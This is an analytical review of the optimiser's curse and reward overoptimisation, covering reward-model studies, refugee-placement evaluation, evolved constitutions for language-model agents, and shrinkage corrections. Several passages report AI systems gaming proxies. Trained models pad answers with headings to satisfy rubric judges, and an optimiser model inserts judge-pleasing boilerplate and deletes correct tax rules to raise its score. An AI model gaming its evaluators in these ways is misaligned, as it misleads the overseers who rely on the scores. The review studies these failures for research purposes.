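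Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise cannot produce such a peak, because under their formula a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward. They attribute the peak mainly to extremal Goodhart effects. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may reward length well beyond the point where it helps. The search then finds answers much longer than any in the proxy's training data.

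Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the errors depend on true value. They examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts and mostly found light tails. If light-tailed errors were independent of true value, the gold reward would keep rising rather than fall. They allow that a stronger search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had them.

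### Newer evidence

The 2022 curves describe the effect of more search but give no clear law for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, supply one. They assume that gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the average gain in gold reward over the original model is at most

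σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Two limits combine here. A model that stays within K nats of one that ignores the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data contain no information about any others, and the gain cannot exceed what the best relevant response among those 2M would give.

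The data limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. If every response were relevant (p = 1), 600 comparisons would limit the gain to 3.8σ and 300,000 would limit it to 5.2σ. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further search cannot raise the limit. The bound does not determine whether the gold reward then stays level or falls.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward along each curve. A straight line in √(log M) explained 94.7 to 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method.

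The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root fitted significantly better.

As optimisation increases, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, this curve has at most one turning point whenever the true reward is bounded and non-negative.

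The four curves don't cover every case. Suppose a response at proxy percentile u, from 0 to 1, has true reward u − 1.776u² + 0.924u³. The expected true reward of best-of-n then rises until n is about 2, falls until n is about 10, and rises again. The four curves do cover cases where true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile increases. In general, a decision maker who sees the expected true reward start to fall can't be sure that stopping there is best.

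The closest experiment to norm selection is *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026), because its proxy is also a weighted sum of explicit judgements. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, such as "well-organized", and gives each a weight. An inexpensive language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one both graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions.

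For the largest medical model, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 per cent at step 600.

Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied the structural criteria but had little content. The cheaper judge's errors were almost all in the answer's favour. The gold judge is also a language model, so its absolute scores could be inaccurate, but a constant bias could not make one curve fall while the other rises.

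### What the remedies achieved

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. They selected from up to 12,500 responses. Using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between them, prevented any visible overoptimisation. Using the plain average still led to overoptimisation when some labels had been reversed.

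In reinforcement learning, these two cautious scores reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL divergence penalty eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

Ensembles only help with errors that their members do not share. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) analyses a simple case in which m equally good scorers have a pairwise correlation of η. Together they are as informative as m / (1 + η(m − 1)) uncorrelated scorers. With a correlation of 0.5, five scorers are as informative as about 1.7 uncorrelated ones, and adding more never raises that number above 2.

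A divergence budget limits how far the optimised model may move from the original. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like stopping optimisation early. It limited the damage by keeping the model closer to the original, but it did not improve the gold reward at any given distance.

Kwa and colleagues show that such a budget can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. An optimised model could behave like the original almost all the time but very occasionally produce a response whose proxy reward far exceeds its true value. Its average proxy reward could then be arbitrarily high, with almost no divergence from the original model and no gain in true value.

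Aouad and colleagues suggest matching the budget to the data, at about log(pM) nats. Khalaf and colleagues instead calculate the stopping point from a sample of responses with known true rewards. In one test, they made the proxy misleading only for the top 5 per cent of responses. Once there were about 50 responses to choose from, tuning the selection to be less strict raised the true reward by about 10 per cent compared with always taking the top response. A council would find this hard to copy because it rarely knows a rule's true value before adopting it.

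Rubric dropout removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. With about half the criteria removed, the largest models' average gold score between steps 400 and 600 was 30.1 per cent on medicine, compared with 28.2 per cent without dropout, and 57.4 per cent on science, compared with 50.4 per cent. Scores still declined during training, falling 16.4 points from their peak on science.

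Removing 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none, probably because too little of the rubric was left. Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them independently, because a near-duplicate could otherwise keep rewarding the same shortcut. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences could be chance.

### How far the evidence applies to rules

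Norm selection has the same basic set-up as these experiments, in that the solver maximises a proxy built from a limited number of fallible judgements. But no published experiment seems to have measured a gold score for rule sets as the search widens, so the case for overoptimisation in norm selection depends on how similar it is to the problems studied in these experiments.

Measured in nats, the solver optimises much harder. With 100 compatible candidates, selecting one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets takes about 69 nats, against 8 for best-of-8,192. But Gao and colleagues warn against comparing different optimisation methods by their nats, and the comparison is misleading here. When no rules conflict, the 69 nats are the total for 100 separate decisions to adopt or reject a rule, at 0.69 nats each, so overestimating the music rule does not affect the decision about dogs.

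Sets that contain the same norms also share those norms' errors, which reduces the expected disappointment. In the earlier example of 100 worthless norms with an error of 0.3 each, the expected disappointment was 12. It would be about 24 if each of the 2¹⁰⁰ sets had its own independent error, as large as that of a typical set of 50 norms.

Norm selection is more like the language model experiments when rules compete. If a council has room for one rule and receives 1,000 proposals, it is in effect doing best-of-1,000 selection, and one extreme overestimate can displace every good proposal. Tight budgets and long lists of incompatible proposals therefore increase the similarity, even though they reduce the number of permitted sets.

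Fixing the candidates offers real protection, because the solver can only choose from rules that somebody has already judged. A language model under optimisation, by contrast, can produce kinds of responses that the reward model never encountered in training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this drift towards poorly covered responses as the point where the proxy breaks down.

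The protection covers individual rules but not their combinations. People judged each of the ten park restrictions separately, but nobody judged the empty park that results from combining them. An additive score can't represent such interactions, and a solver free to adopt many rules will often choose sets unlike anything the judges had in mind. This is probably the most realistic way for harder optimisation to do harm in norm selection, and collecting more answers to the same questions would not reduce that harm.

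The alignment score is also much easier to read than a neural network. An official can see which judgements put a rule in the chosen set and check those first. The rubrics of Yang and colleagues were just as readable, but their gold scores still fell because nobody checked the cheaper judge's verdicts during training. Checking is more practical for a council, because ten chosen rules and five values involve only 100 judgements, while a training run involves far too many verdicts for people to review.

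Both protections weaken if the candidates were themselves produced by optimisation. Campaigners who know the scoring formula can draft proposals to suit it. A council could also ask a language model for 10,000 proposals and keep the 100 with the highest estimates, which would be best-of-n selection before the solver starts. The same problem arises when developers optimise the text of a constitution or a prompt against a score, because their search generates the candidates as it runs.

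## Experiments with optimised rules and policies

An optimised rule set can fall short of its score because of noise or systematic error in the score, or because conditions changed after the rules were chosen. Scoring the rules again on fresh data reveals noise, but detecting systematic error requires an independent measure of value. The effect of changed conditions can be seen only by trying the rules under them. The experiments closest to norm selection concern refugee placement and written rules for AI agents, and most include only one of these tests.

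### Refugee placement with nothing to gain

Resettlement agencies in the United States choose a location for each arriving refugee who has no existing ties in the country. In 2018 Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*. A statistical model predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each location. A solver then assigns refugees to locations to maximise predicted employment without exceeding any location's capacity.

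The problem has nearly the same form as norm selection, with yes-or-no choices, an estimated value for each, and limits on how they combine. The researchers estimated the benefit by comparing predicted employment under the chosen assignment with actual employment under the agency's own placements. A council does much the same when it reports the winning norm system's alignment score as the benefit of adopting that system.

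Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this kind of evaluation in a simulation where no assignment of refugees to locations could beat a random one. They matched the simulated refugees and 43 locations to the published figures, but made each refugee's chance of a job the average of a personal score and a location score. With every place filled, the expected number of jobs is then the same for every assignment. For example, if two refugees score 0.6 and 0.2 and two locations score 0.4 and 0.2, the expected number of jobs is 0.7 whichever refugee goes where.

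One study trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, then optimised the placement of 1,000 new ones, repeating the exercise 250 times. With boosted decision trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study, the usual evaluation showed employment rising by about 60 per cent, but the true gain was zero. Earlier studies of real refugees had used the same kind of evaluation to estimate gains of 22 to 75 per cent.

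Two other types of model also produced smaller false gains. Bastani and colleagues warn against treating those models as safer, because the ranking by size of false gain changed in other versions of the simulation. All three types made fairly accurate predictions for new refugees, but these accuracy checks average over ordinary placements, while the solver picks the placements with the most favourable predictions.

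The same evaluation is common elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal, for papers that estimate a model, use it to optimise a decision and report an improvement. A language model narrowed 875 search results to 111, and the researchers read those and kept 55. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate what the new decisions would have achieved, and 35 of the 53 used the same model that had picked the decisions.

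Twenty-five of the 53 papers defended the estimate by pointing to the model's accuracy, and 19 by pointing to its stability. Only five tried to allow for or correct errors in the model. Nine gave confidence intervals, but none accounted for the optimisation. The survey shows how widespread the method is in one journal, but not how much any of the 53 overstated its results.

### Why splitting the data does not remove the false gain

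Researchers can choose a rule set with one model and evaluate it with another, trained on separate data, so that noise in the second model's estimates is unrelated to the choice. Separate data doesn't solve the whole problem, though, because models of the same type can make the same mistake whatever data they are trained on.

Bastani and colleagues prove this with two constructed examples. In the first, the value of music in the park rises steadily with volume, reaches 1 at 90 per cent of full volume, and then drops to 0 at full volume. A researcher with unlimited, noise-free data on every volume fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line fits well, with a typical error of 0.18. But it keeps rising up to full volume, so full volume looks best, with a predicted value of 0.95 and a true value of 0. Splitting the data doesn't correct the error, because both halves produce the same line.

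The second example relies on regularisation and needs no such mismatch. Regularisation is a standard technique that keeps a model's coefficients small to stop the model from fitting noise. Suppose a personal trait helps refugees equally in locations A and B, but nearly everybody in the data went to B. It is hard to tell from the data whether the trait helps everywhere or only in B, so regularisation splits the effect equally between the two explanations.

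In the fitted model, the trait then matters only half as much in A. The solver sends people with a lot of the trait to B and people with little of it to A, but the predicted gain does not exist. For a normally distributed trait, this false gain is about a fifth of the effect of one standard deviation of the trait. A second sample of refugees would very probably produce nearly the same result.

The refugee simulation tested bootstrapping, which retrains the model on random redraws from the same data, rather than a clean split. For the boosted trees, bootstrapping reduced the false gain, but it remained large. Bastani and colleagues attribute much of that model's error to instability, which is noise, and the redraws contain some of the noise in the original data.

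For LASSO, a regression that drops weak predictors, bootstrapping did not reduce the false gain. The model's form did not match the simulated world, so systematic error is the more likely explanation. The case against independent splits therefore depends on the two constructed examples, which show that a split can fail but not how often.

### The reply with real refugees

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the refugee researchers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, which returns to real data from the resettlement agency Global Refuge. The agency had placed people without regard to their job prospects in each location, so some happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them.

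Inverse probability weighting uses only the outcomes of people whose placement matched the policy's choice, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. It needs no predictions, but it is noisy because few people match. Augmented weighting starts from the predictions and corrects them using the errors observed among the same people. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

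| Method | Original 2018 data and model | All of 2016, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Augmented weighting | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Augmented weighting, adjusted by location | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

About 34 per cent of the refugees actually had jobs, so 13.2 points would be a 39 per cent improvement. Grouping the smallest locations together in the 2018 data gave higher estimates, from 14.6 to 17.7 points, and every interval was above zero.

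Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original results. The new estimates make it likely that the algorithm would have helped, but they are too imprecise to show that the original figure was accurate. All three intervals for the 2018 data in the table include a gain of 5 points. If that were the true gain, the predictions would have been more than twice as large.

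Both groups cite regularisation to explain their results. Bansak and colleagues suggest that it made their predictions too cautious, which would counteract any optimism from selection. Bastani and colleagues show that it can create false gains. Both can be right. Regularisation understates the benefit of matching when it shrinks real differences between locations, which cannot happen in a simulation that has none. It can also create a false difference by splitting a shared effect, as in the example of A and B.

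The simulation shows that the usual evaluation can produce a large estimated gain whether or not a real one exists. Bastani and colleagues point out that it does not show the real placements were useless. Global Refuge's nearly random placements made a better check possible. A council can seldom run a similar check, because it does not adopt rules at random.

### Constitutions that a search wrote

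Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, optimised actual written rules. Their society consists of six agents, all running on the same language model, which collect wood, stone and gems on a small grid for two building projects. Every ten turns, an overseer removes the agent that has contributed least. The agents follow a constitution, a short list of rules in order of priority. Its score is

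0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

and, because the overseer always removes four agents, the highest possible score is 0.6.

Kumar and colleagues had a language model revise the constitutions over 30 rounds, and scored each candidate on the average of two simulated runs. The best, from round 23, scored 0.577. They then scored it on eight new runs, but the average they report, 0.556, also includes the two runs from the search. If those two averaged 0.577, the new ones averaged about 0.551. The figures do not quite agree, since the paper also gives the top of the range for all ten runs as 0.570, which is lower than 0.577. With either average, the score fell by between 0.02 and 0.03.

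This is the optimiser's curse on a small scale, and noise is enough to explain it. The improvement from the search was much larger. A constitution that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest averaged 0.249 over ten runs, and one that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in a single attempt averaged 0.332. The comparison with Claude's constitution favours the search, though, because Claude's instructions described the game but not the scoring formula.

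The winning constitution also came from the best of five searches. Three simpler searches with identical settings reached 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. The other two maintained three populations of constitutions, exchanged the best between them, and reached 0.530 and 0.577. A team that ran only one search might have ended up with a constitution no better than Claude's.

Fresh runs can reveal noise in the scores but not errors in the scoring formula. Two of the six agents survived under each of these three constitutions, so the difference in scores comes almost entirely from productivity. The evolved constitution's top rule is to deposit needed resources immediately, and messages and other social actions fell from 62 per cent of all actions to 1 per cent. In this game, sending a message uses a turn an agent could have spent gathering. The formula does not count any other benefits that agents, or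 people, might get from talking to each other.

### When cooperation stops paying

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared evolved constitutions with rules that the agents made for themselves. Agents that made their own rules started with none. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two amendments, which the group adopted or rejected by majority vote. Other groups followed a fixed constitution from an earlier search or had no constitution.

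One comparison used a public goods game. In each round, six agents each receive 10 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by a number m and divides it equally among them. If all the agents contribute everything and m is 1.5, each gets back 15 tokens. If m is 0.75, each gets back 7.5 and would have done better to keep the 10.

The search ran with m at 1.5 and produced rules that told agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to pay a token to punish anybody who contributed less. Niranjani and colleagues then kept these rules fixed and varied m, with ten runs per condition. The table gives average scores on a version of the same stability formula.

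| Multiplier m | No constitution | Deliberation | Evolved constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules ranked first in the game they were tuned for and last once contributions lost value. Noise cannot explain the reversal, because the gap of about 0.06 at the lowest multiplier is more than four times the larger of the two standard deviations. The search had not overrated its rules for the original game either, since they kept a clear lead there in the ten test runs. The problem was that the rules stayed the same when the conditions changed. A town might have the same problem if it made residents pay into a maintenance fund because the government topped up every payment by half, then kept the requirement after the government began taking a quarter of each payment instead.

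The scores are hard to interpret because Niranjani and colleagues define productivity in this game as use of the shared pool, so a group that sensibly contributed less should score lower, not higher. The effect on tokens is clearer, because at a multiplier of 0.75 a rule to contribute everything destroys a quarter of each round's tokens. The punishment rule then penalises any agent that stops contributing.

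The experiment is also a poor test of whether deliberation is better than optimisation. The deliberating agents knew the current multiplier, but nobody reran the search after the multiplier changed. More than half of the evolved constitution's shortfall at 0.75 would disappear if the group dropped the constitution without replacing it. The result is better evidence for reviewing optimised rules when circumstances change.

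Two other games did not use the multiplier. Evolved rules beat deliberation by 0.139 in a version of the resource-gathering game, and no method had a significant advantage in a game of bilateral trade. In the 30 deliberation runs of the main comparison, no group of agents proposed punishment. They did somewhat worse as a result when cooperation was beneficial, and probably avoided some losses when it was not.

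### Two runs or five

The searches described so far used very few runs per candidate. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping group, suggests that two runs per candidate can be too few. One of its experiments, on a grid similar to the earlier one, used a search to evolve hostile rules for one team of agents while their opponents kept the winning constitution from the February study. The hostile rules' fitness was 1 minus the opponents' score.

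With two runs per candidate, fitness reached 0.871 in round 5 but fell to 0.508 by round 30. With five runs per candidate, it was still 0.825 at the end. Noise is a plausible reason, because a lucky pair of runs can let a worse set of rules replace a better one. Using five runs instead of two reduces the standard error of each candidate's score by 37 per cent.

The evidence consists of one search with five runs per candidate and two searches with two runs per candidate. The second two-run search lasted 60 rounds, peaked at 0.917 in round 23 and ended at 0.516, so the decline happened twice. But Kumar, Singh and colleagues did not measure how much identical searches differ by chance. In the February study, three searches with the same settings ended as much as 0.28 apart, almost as large as the difference between the endpoints here.

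The decline probably had a second cause besides noise. The language model that revised the hostile rules kept adding instructions for productive work, which the fitness score did not reward, and the average number of rules rose from 5.6 in the first five rounds to 8.6 in the last five. Kumar, Singh and colleagues attribute the decline to both noise and these additions. More runs per candidate would make it easier to notice that the additions do not help, but would not stop the model from proposing them.

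### Higher marks for the same work

When a language model judges the results, its errors can mislead a search even if repeated measurements agree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one language model reviews contracts, flags clauses that break the rules and explains why. Another model judges whether each explanation matches a human reviewer's. An optimiser, also a language model, rewrites the reviewing model's instructions to improve its results.

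One revision required the reviewing model to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms that the judge weighted heavily. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the reviewing model became no more precise at identifying defects.

This error was systematic. Testing on new contracts with the same judge would probably have confirmed the apparent improvement, because the judge preferred certain words whatever the contract. A separate measure, the precision of the flagged defects, showed that nothing had improved. The reward-model curves described earlier have the same cause, but Wahi compares only the results before and after a revision. A follow-up, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), therefore treats the case as evidence that the optimiser exploited the judge, not as a measured curve.

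There is still little documentation of the case. Wahi reports single runs on private systems, with models from one family and test sets of 9 to 100 cases. The 23.1 per cent pass rate must come from a subset, which could be as small as 13 cases with 3 passes, because none of the complete test sets listed could produce that figure.

Wahi also describes a result that looks more like noise, in which the optimiser adjusted the instructions of a judge that rates code quality. The judge's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 80 per cent of the time on the 15 code directories used for the adjustment, but 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54. If the 54 include the original 15, the figure for the other 39 was about 41 per cent. Tuning to a small sample explains at least part of the drop, but the reference ratings changed too, because people had rated 15 of the 54 directories and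 a model calibrated to their ratings had rated the rest.

In another of Wahi's cases, optimisation removed good rules. A fault in the software that loaded human feedback had marked some defective contracts as acceptable, including one that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The reviewing model correctly flagged the omission, and the judge counted the flag as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the reviewing model's instructions. This raised the model's score but made it worse at reviewing contracts.

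## Correcting the estimates before and after the choice

A council can correct for noise at two points. Before running the solver, it can pull unreliable estimates towards a more typical value, which may change which rules the solver chooses. Afterwards, it can work out a more realistic value for the chosen rules, which changes only what it should expect from them.

### Shrinking the estimates

Shrinkage replaces each norm's estimate with its posterior mean. For normally distributed true scores and independent, normally distributed errors, the earlier formula for a candidate's expected true value becomes

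m + k × (estimate − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the prior mean, τ is the standard deviation of the true scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. Noisier estimates have a smaller shrinkage factor k, so they end up closer to the prior mean.

Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by posterior means instead of raw estimates. This is easy in norm selection because the alignment score of a norm system is a sum, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. A council can therefore run the same integer program on the posterior means to find the sound norm system with the highest expected true score. This also works when the errors are correlated, but the council must then calculate each posterior mean from all the estimates together.

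The calculation assumes that the relevances are known. If the ranking of values is also uncertain, and for unrelated reasons, the council can use the average of the possible relevances, weighted by their probabilities. In the litter example, an official might think there is a 60 per cent chance that civility counts double and a 40 per cent chance that timeliness does. The duty to clean litter in one's way scores 0.3 under the first ranking and −0.6 under the second, an average of −0.06. Permission to kick litter aside averages −0.2, and the duty to clean all litter averages −0.6. All three averages are negative, so the best choice is to adopt no rule, even though adopting one would be best under either ranking alone.

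If some values are harder to measure than others, the council should shrink each value's judgements separately before adding them up. With a prior mean of zero, a value with a relevance of 2 and a shrinkage factor of one half counts as much as a perfectly measured value with a relevance of 1. If a town dislikes its most important value losing influence because it is hard to survey, it can restore that influence by collecting better judgements about that value.

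### When shrinkage changes the choice

If the prior mean is zero and all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage multiplies every norm's score by the same factor k. When k is one half, a norm system's estimated total of 12 drops to 6, but the totals of all its rivals halve as well. The solver therefore picks the same norm system as before, with a lower estimate of its value.

Under these conditions, shrinkage also preserves the advantage of obligations over permissions. The permission factor scales a permission's true score and its error by the same proportion, so k is the same for both types of norm. Shrinkage towards zero cannot reverse a sign either, so it would not change the narrow Czech recommendation to permit adoption.

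When estimates are unequally noisy, shrinking them can change the choice. Suppose two incompatible norms have estimates of 0.9 and 0.7, with noise standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.2. With a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation of 0.4, the shrinkage factors are 0.31 and 0.80, and the posterior means are 0.28 and 0.56. The solver would pick the first norm from the raw estimates but the second from the posterior means.

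A prior mean other than zero can change the choice even when the noise is equal. If m is the prior mean, the posterior mean is k × estimate + (1 − k) × m, so each adopted norm adds the same extra amount, (1 − k) × m, to the set's estimated value. A positive prior mean favours larger sets, and a negative one favours smaller sets. If the council must adopt exactly ten norms, every set gets the same total extra amount, so the choice doesn't change.

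When no norms conflict, a norm is worth adopting if its estimate exceeds −m × σ²/τ². In the earlier town with similar proposals and poor judgements, the threshold is −1.8, so shrinkage would lead the council to adopt almost every proposal. In the town with varied proposals and good judgements, the threshold is −0.02, so shrinkage would hardly change the choice.

### Where the prior comes from

Muehlhauser calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagrees in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith considers the solution a wrong-way reduction, the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that needs something people don't usually have, in this case the prior.

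Coverage Critic accepts that Bayesian correction may work very well for an organisation with plenty of past data on the estimated and measured value of similar activities. Most charitable programmes lack such data. Treating all possibilities as equally likely is sometimes sensible and sometimes terrible because, as Coverage Critic puts it, "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." Adjusting estimates by intuition may be wise, but Coverage Critic objects to calling this Bayesian because the label makes ordinary critical thinking sound like an established mathematical method.

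GiveWell has since adopted adjustments for the optimiser's curse. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, it concedes that it doesn't know whether the adjustments are correct, because it typically can't observe the true values.

In the example of two incompatible norms, a guessed prior distorts the value claimed for the chosen norm more than it affects the choice itself. Prior standard deviations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 give the second norm posterior means of 0.35, 0.56 and 0.66, but the second norm ranks above the first for any prior standard deviation below 1.04. The choice is more sensitive to the prior mean, because the first norm ranks higher if that mean is above about 0.58. A council can run this check on any recommendation before arguing about the exact prior.

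The hierarchical reply to the objection is to estimate the prior from the candidates themselves. Smith and Winkler suggest a version that, according to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, shrinks each estimate towards a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of all the estimates. Empirical Bayes methods go further and take both the mean and the spread from the data. The simplest version uses the average estimate as m and calculates

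τ² = variance of the estimates − average noise variance

This tells the two towns apart, even though the estimates have a variance of 0.10 in both. If sample sizes or repeated questions show that noise accounts for 0.09 of that 0.10, then τ is 0.1 and the council should adopt nearly everything. If noise accounts for only 0.01, τ is 0.3 and the solver's choice is sound. The council could also estimate k by running the survey twice. If the errors are independent and equally large in both rounds, the correlation between the norms' first and second scores equals k.

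This reply works well for a long list of similar proposals. With few proposals, the estimate of τ is poor. Even with 100, about a quarter of the time the town with poor judgements would find that noise seemed to explain all the variation. A rule on music and a rule on property tax also probably don't belong to one distribution.

How well a correction works also depends on the shape of the distribution of true values. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) tested an empirical Bayes method that assumes this distribution is normal. Their simulations used estimates of how well children from poor families do in different American neighbourhoods. The method reduced the overestimation of the best neighbourhoods but did not remove it. Its intervals contained the true value as little as 1 per cent of the time in some areas and more than 80 per cent in others. They did worse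 on average where the true values were further from normal.

### Shrinkage at Meta

A single shrinkage rule can shrink the estimate for an exceptional option too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy for Meta's product experiments, which compare users who see a change with users who don't. The method replaces the prior variance τ² with the product of two numbers, one shared by all the experiments and one specific to each. An estimate far from the prior mean raises the number specific to its experiment, which weakens the shrinkage. An outstanding change therefore keeps more of its estimated effect, but so does a change whose estimate is extreme because of luck.

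In simulations, ordinary shrinkage did best when its prior was correct. The hybrid did better when the prior mean was wrong or the true effects had heavy tails, and it beat uncorrected estimates in every setting. Mudd and colleagues also compared the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated.

| Method | Average absolute error (× 1,000) | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.280 | 92% |
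| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

The hybrid reduced the average error by 21 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary shrinkage. It did not improve the intervals, which already had good coverage without correction. The test is unusually persuasive because it used repeated experiments, but few councils have a comparable archive.

A council that has shrunk its estimates might wonder whether it must correct them again because it picked the rule set with the highest one. Senn (2008) discusses the statistician Dawid's observation that the Bayesian posterior for a quantity is the same whether someone chose the quantity before or after seeing the data. Dawid found nothing illogical in this, but advised care about the kind of prior that makes it possible.

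Mudd and colleagues explain that the reasoning applies when someone tests many different changes and asks about those that passed, because each change has its own true effect from the prior distribution. It fails when someone tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the favourable tests. So it applies to a council that picks from 100 proposals, but not to one that repeats a survey about a single proposal until the result is good and discards the earlier surveys. In that case, shrinking the last result won't be enough to correct it.

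### Scoring the chosen rules again

The most direct way to correct the estimate after the choice is to collect new judgements about the chosen rules and add up their scores again. The errors in the new judgements did not influence the choice, so they average out to zero. In the earlier example of 100 worthless norms, the solver selected about 50 with an estimated total of 12. A second survey of the same size would put their total at 0 on average, with a standard error of 2.1. The council would need new judgements for only the 50 chosen norms.

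The second score stays unbiased only if the council doesn't use it to choose again. If the council drops every rule that did badly the second time and reports the second scores of the rest, it has selected on the new errors as well. The same happens if it tries several rule sets and reports the best of their second scores.

A council with no budget for a second survey could split the first one, choosing the rules with half the answers and scoring them with the other half. This also removes the bias, but it makes the choice worse. Andrews and colleagues measured this loss in simulations based on JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites. Picking the best site from half the data reduced the true benefit of the chosen site by an average of $514, or about 26 per cent.

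Cross-validation repeats the split so that every measurement is used both for choosing and for scoring. In the simplest form, the analyst leaves out one measurement, chooses a rule set using the others, and scores that choice on the one left out. The analyst repeats this for every measurement and averages the scores.

Cross-validation performed badly in the example from Gupta and colleagues with 100 free choices and three measurements of each. The rules chosen from all three measurements had an average true total of 2.97, but cross-validation estimated it at −1.86. A council that believed this estimate would have adopted nothing and lost the benefit. The estimate was accurate for the rules chosen from only two measurements, whose true total was −1.87. With plenty of data, leaving out a little hardly changes the choice, so the problem disappears.

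### Corrections that reuse the same judgements

Gupta and colleagues avoid holding back any data. Their method uses a relationship between disappointment and noise. If all the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

expected disappointment = σ × (rate at which the expected highest total rises with σ)

For the 100 worthless norms, the expected highest total is about 40σ, so it rises by 40 for each unit of σ. At a σ of 0.3, the expected disappointment is 12, which is the whole estimated total. An analyst doesn't know the true scores, but can approximate this rate of increase by adding a little artificial noise to the estimates, solving the program again and measuring how much the highest total rises.

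In the same example, the corrected estimate averaged 2.95 with three measurements and −1.89 with two, each 0.02 below the true total. Gupta and colleagues also tested the method on ambulance dispatch, using records of cardiac arrests in Ontario, and found it more accurate than cross-validation.

Their strongest guarantees cover problems that split into many small ones once a few choices are fixed or a few constraints are removed. Norm selection often fits, since incompatible norms tend to form small clusters and a budget is a single constraint. The relative error shrinks as the number of norms grows, even if the data on each norm stay scarce. The method therefore suits a council with hundreds of proposals better than one choosing among four closing times.

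The guarantees also hold for a family of selection methods, including some that shrink the estimates first. A council could therefore try several amounts of shrinkage and keep the one with the highest corrected total. This partly answers the complaint about guessed priors, because the council would use the data to find which guess works best.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang derive another formula in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023). It generalises Akaike's information criterion, which penalises a statistical model for each parameter fitted to the data, and it avoids having to solve the problem repeatedly, as cross-validation does. The formula applies to decisions that depend on fitted parameters, so it probably suits adjustable tax rates better than yes-or-no norms.

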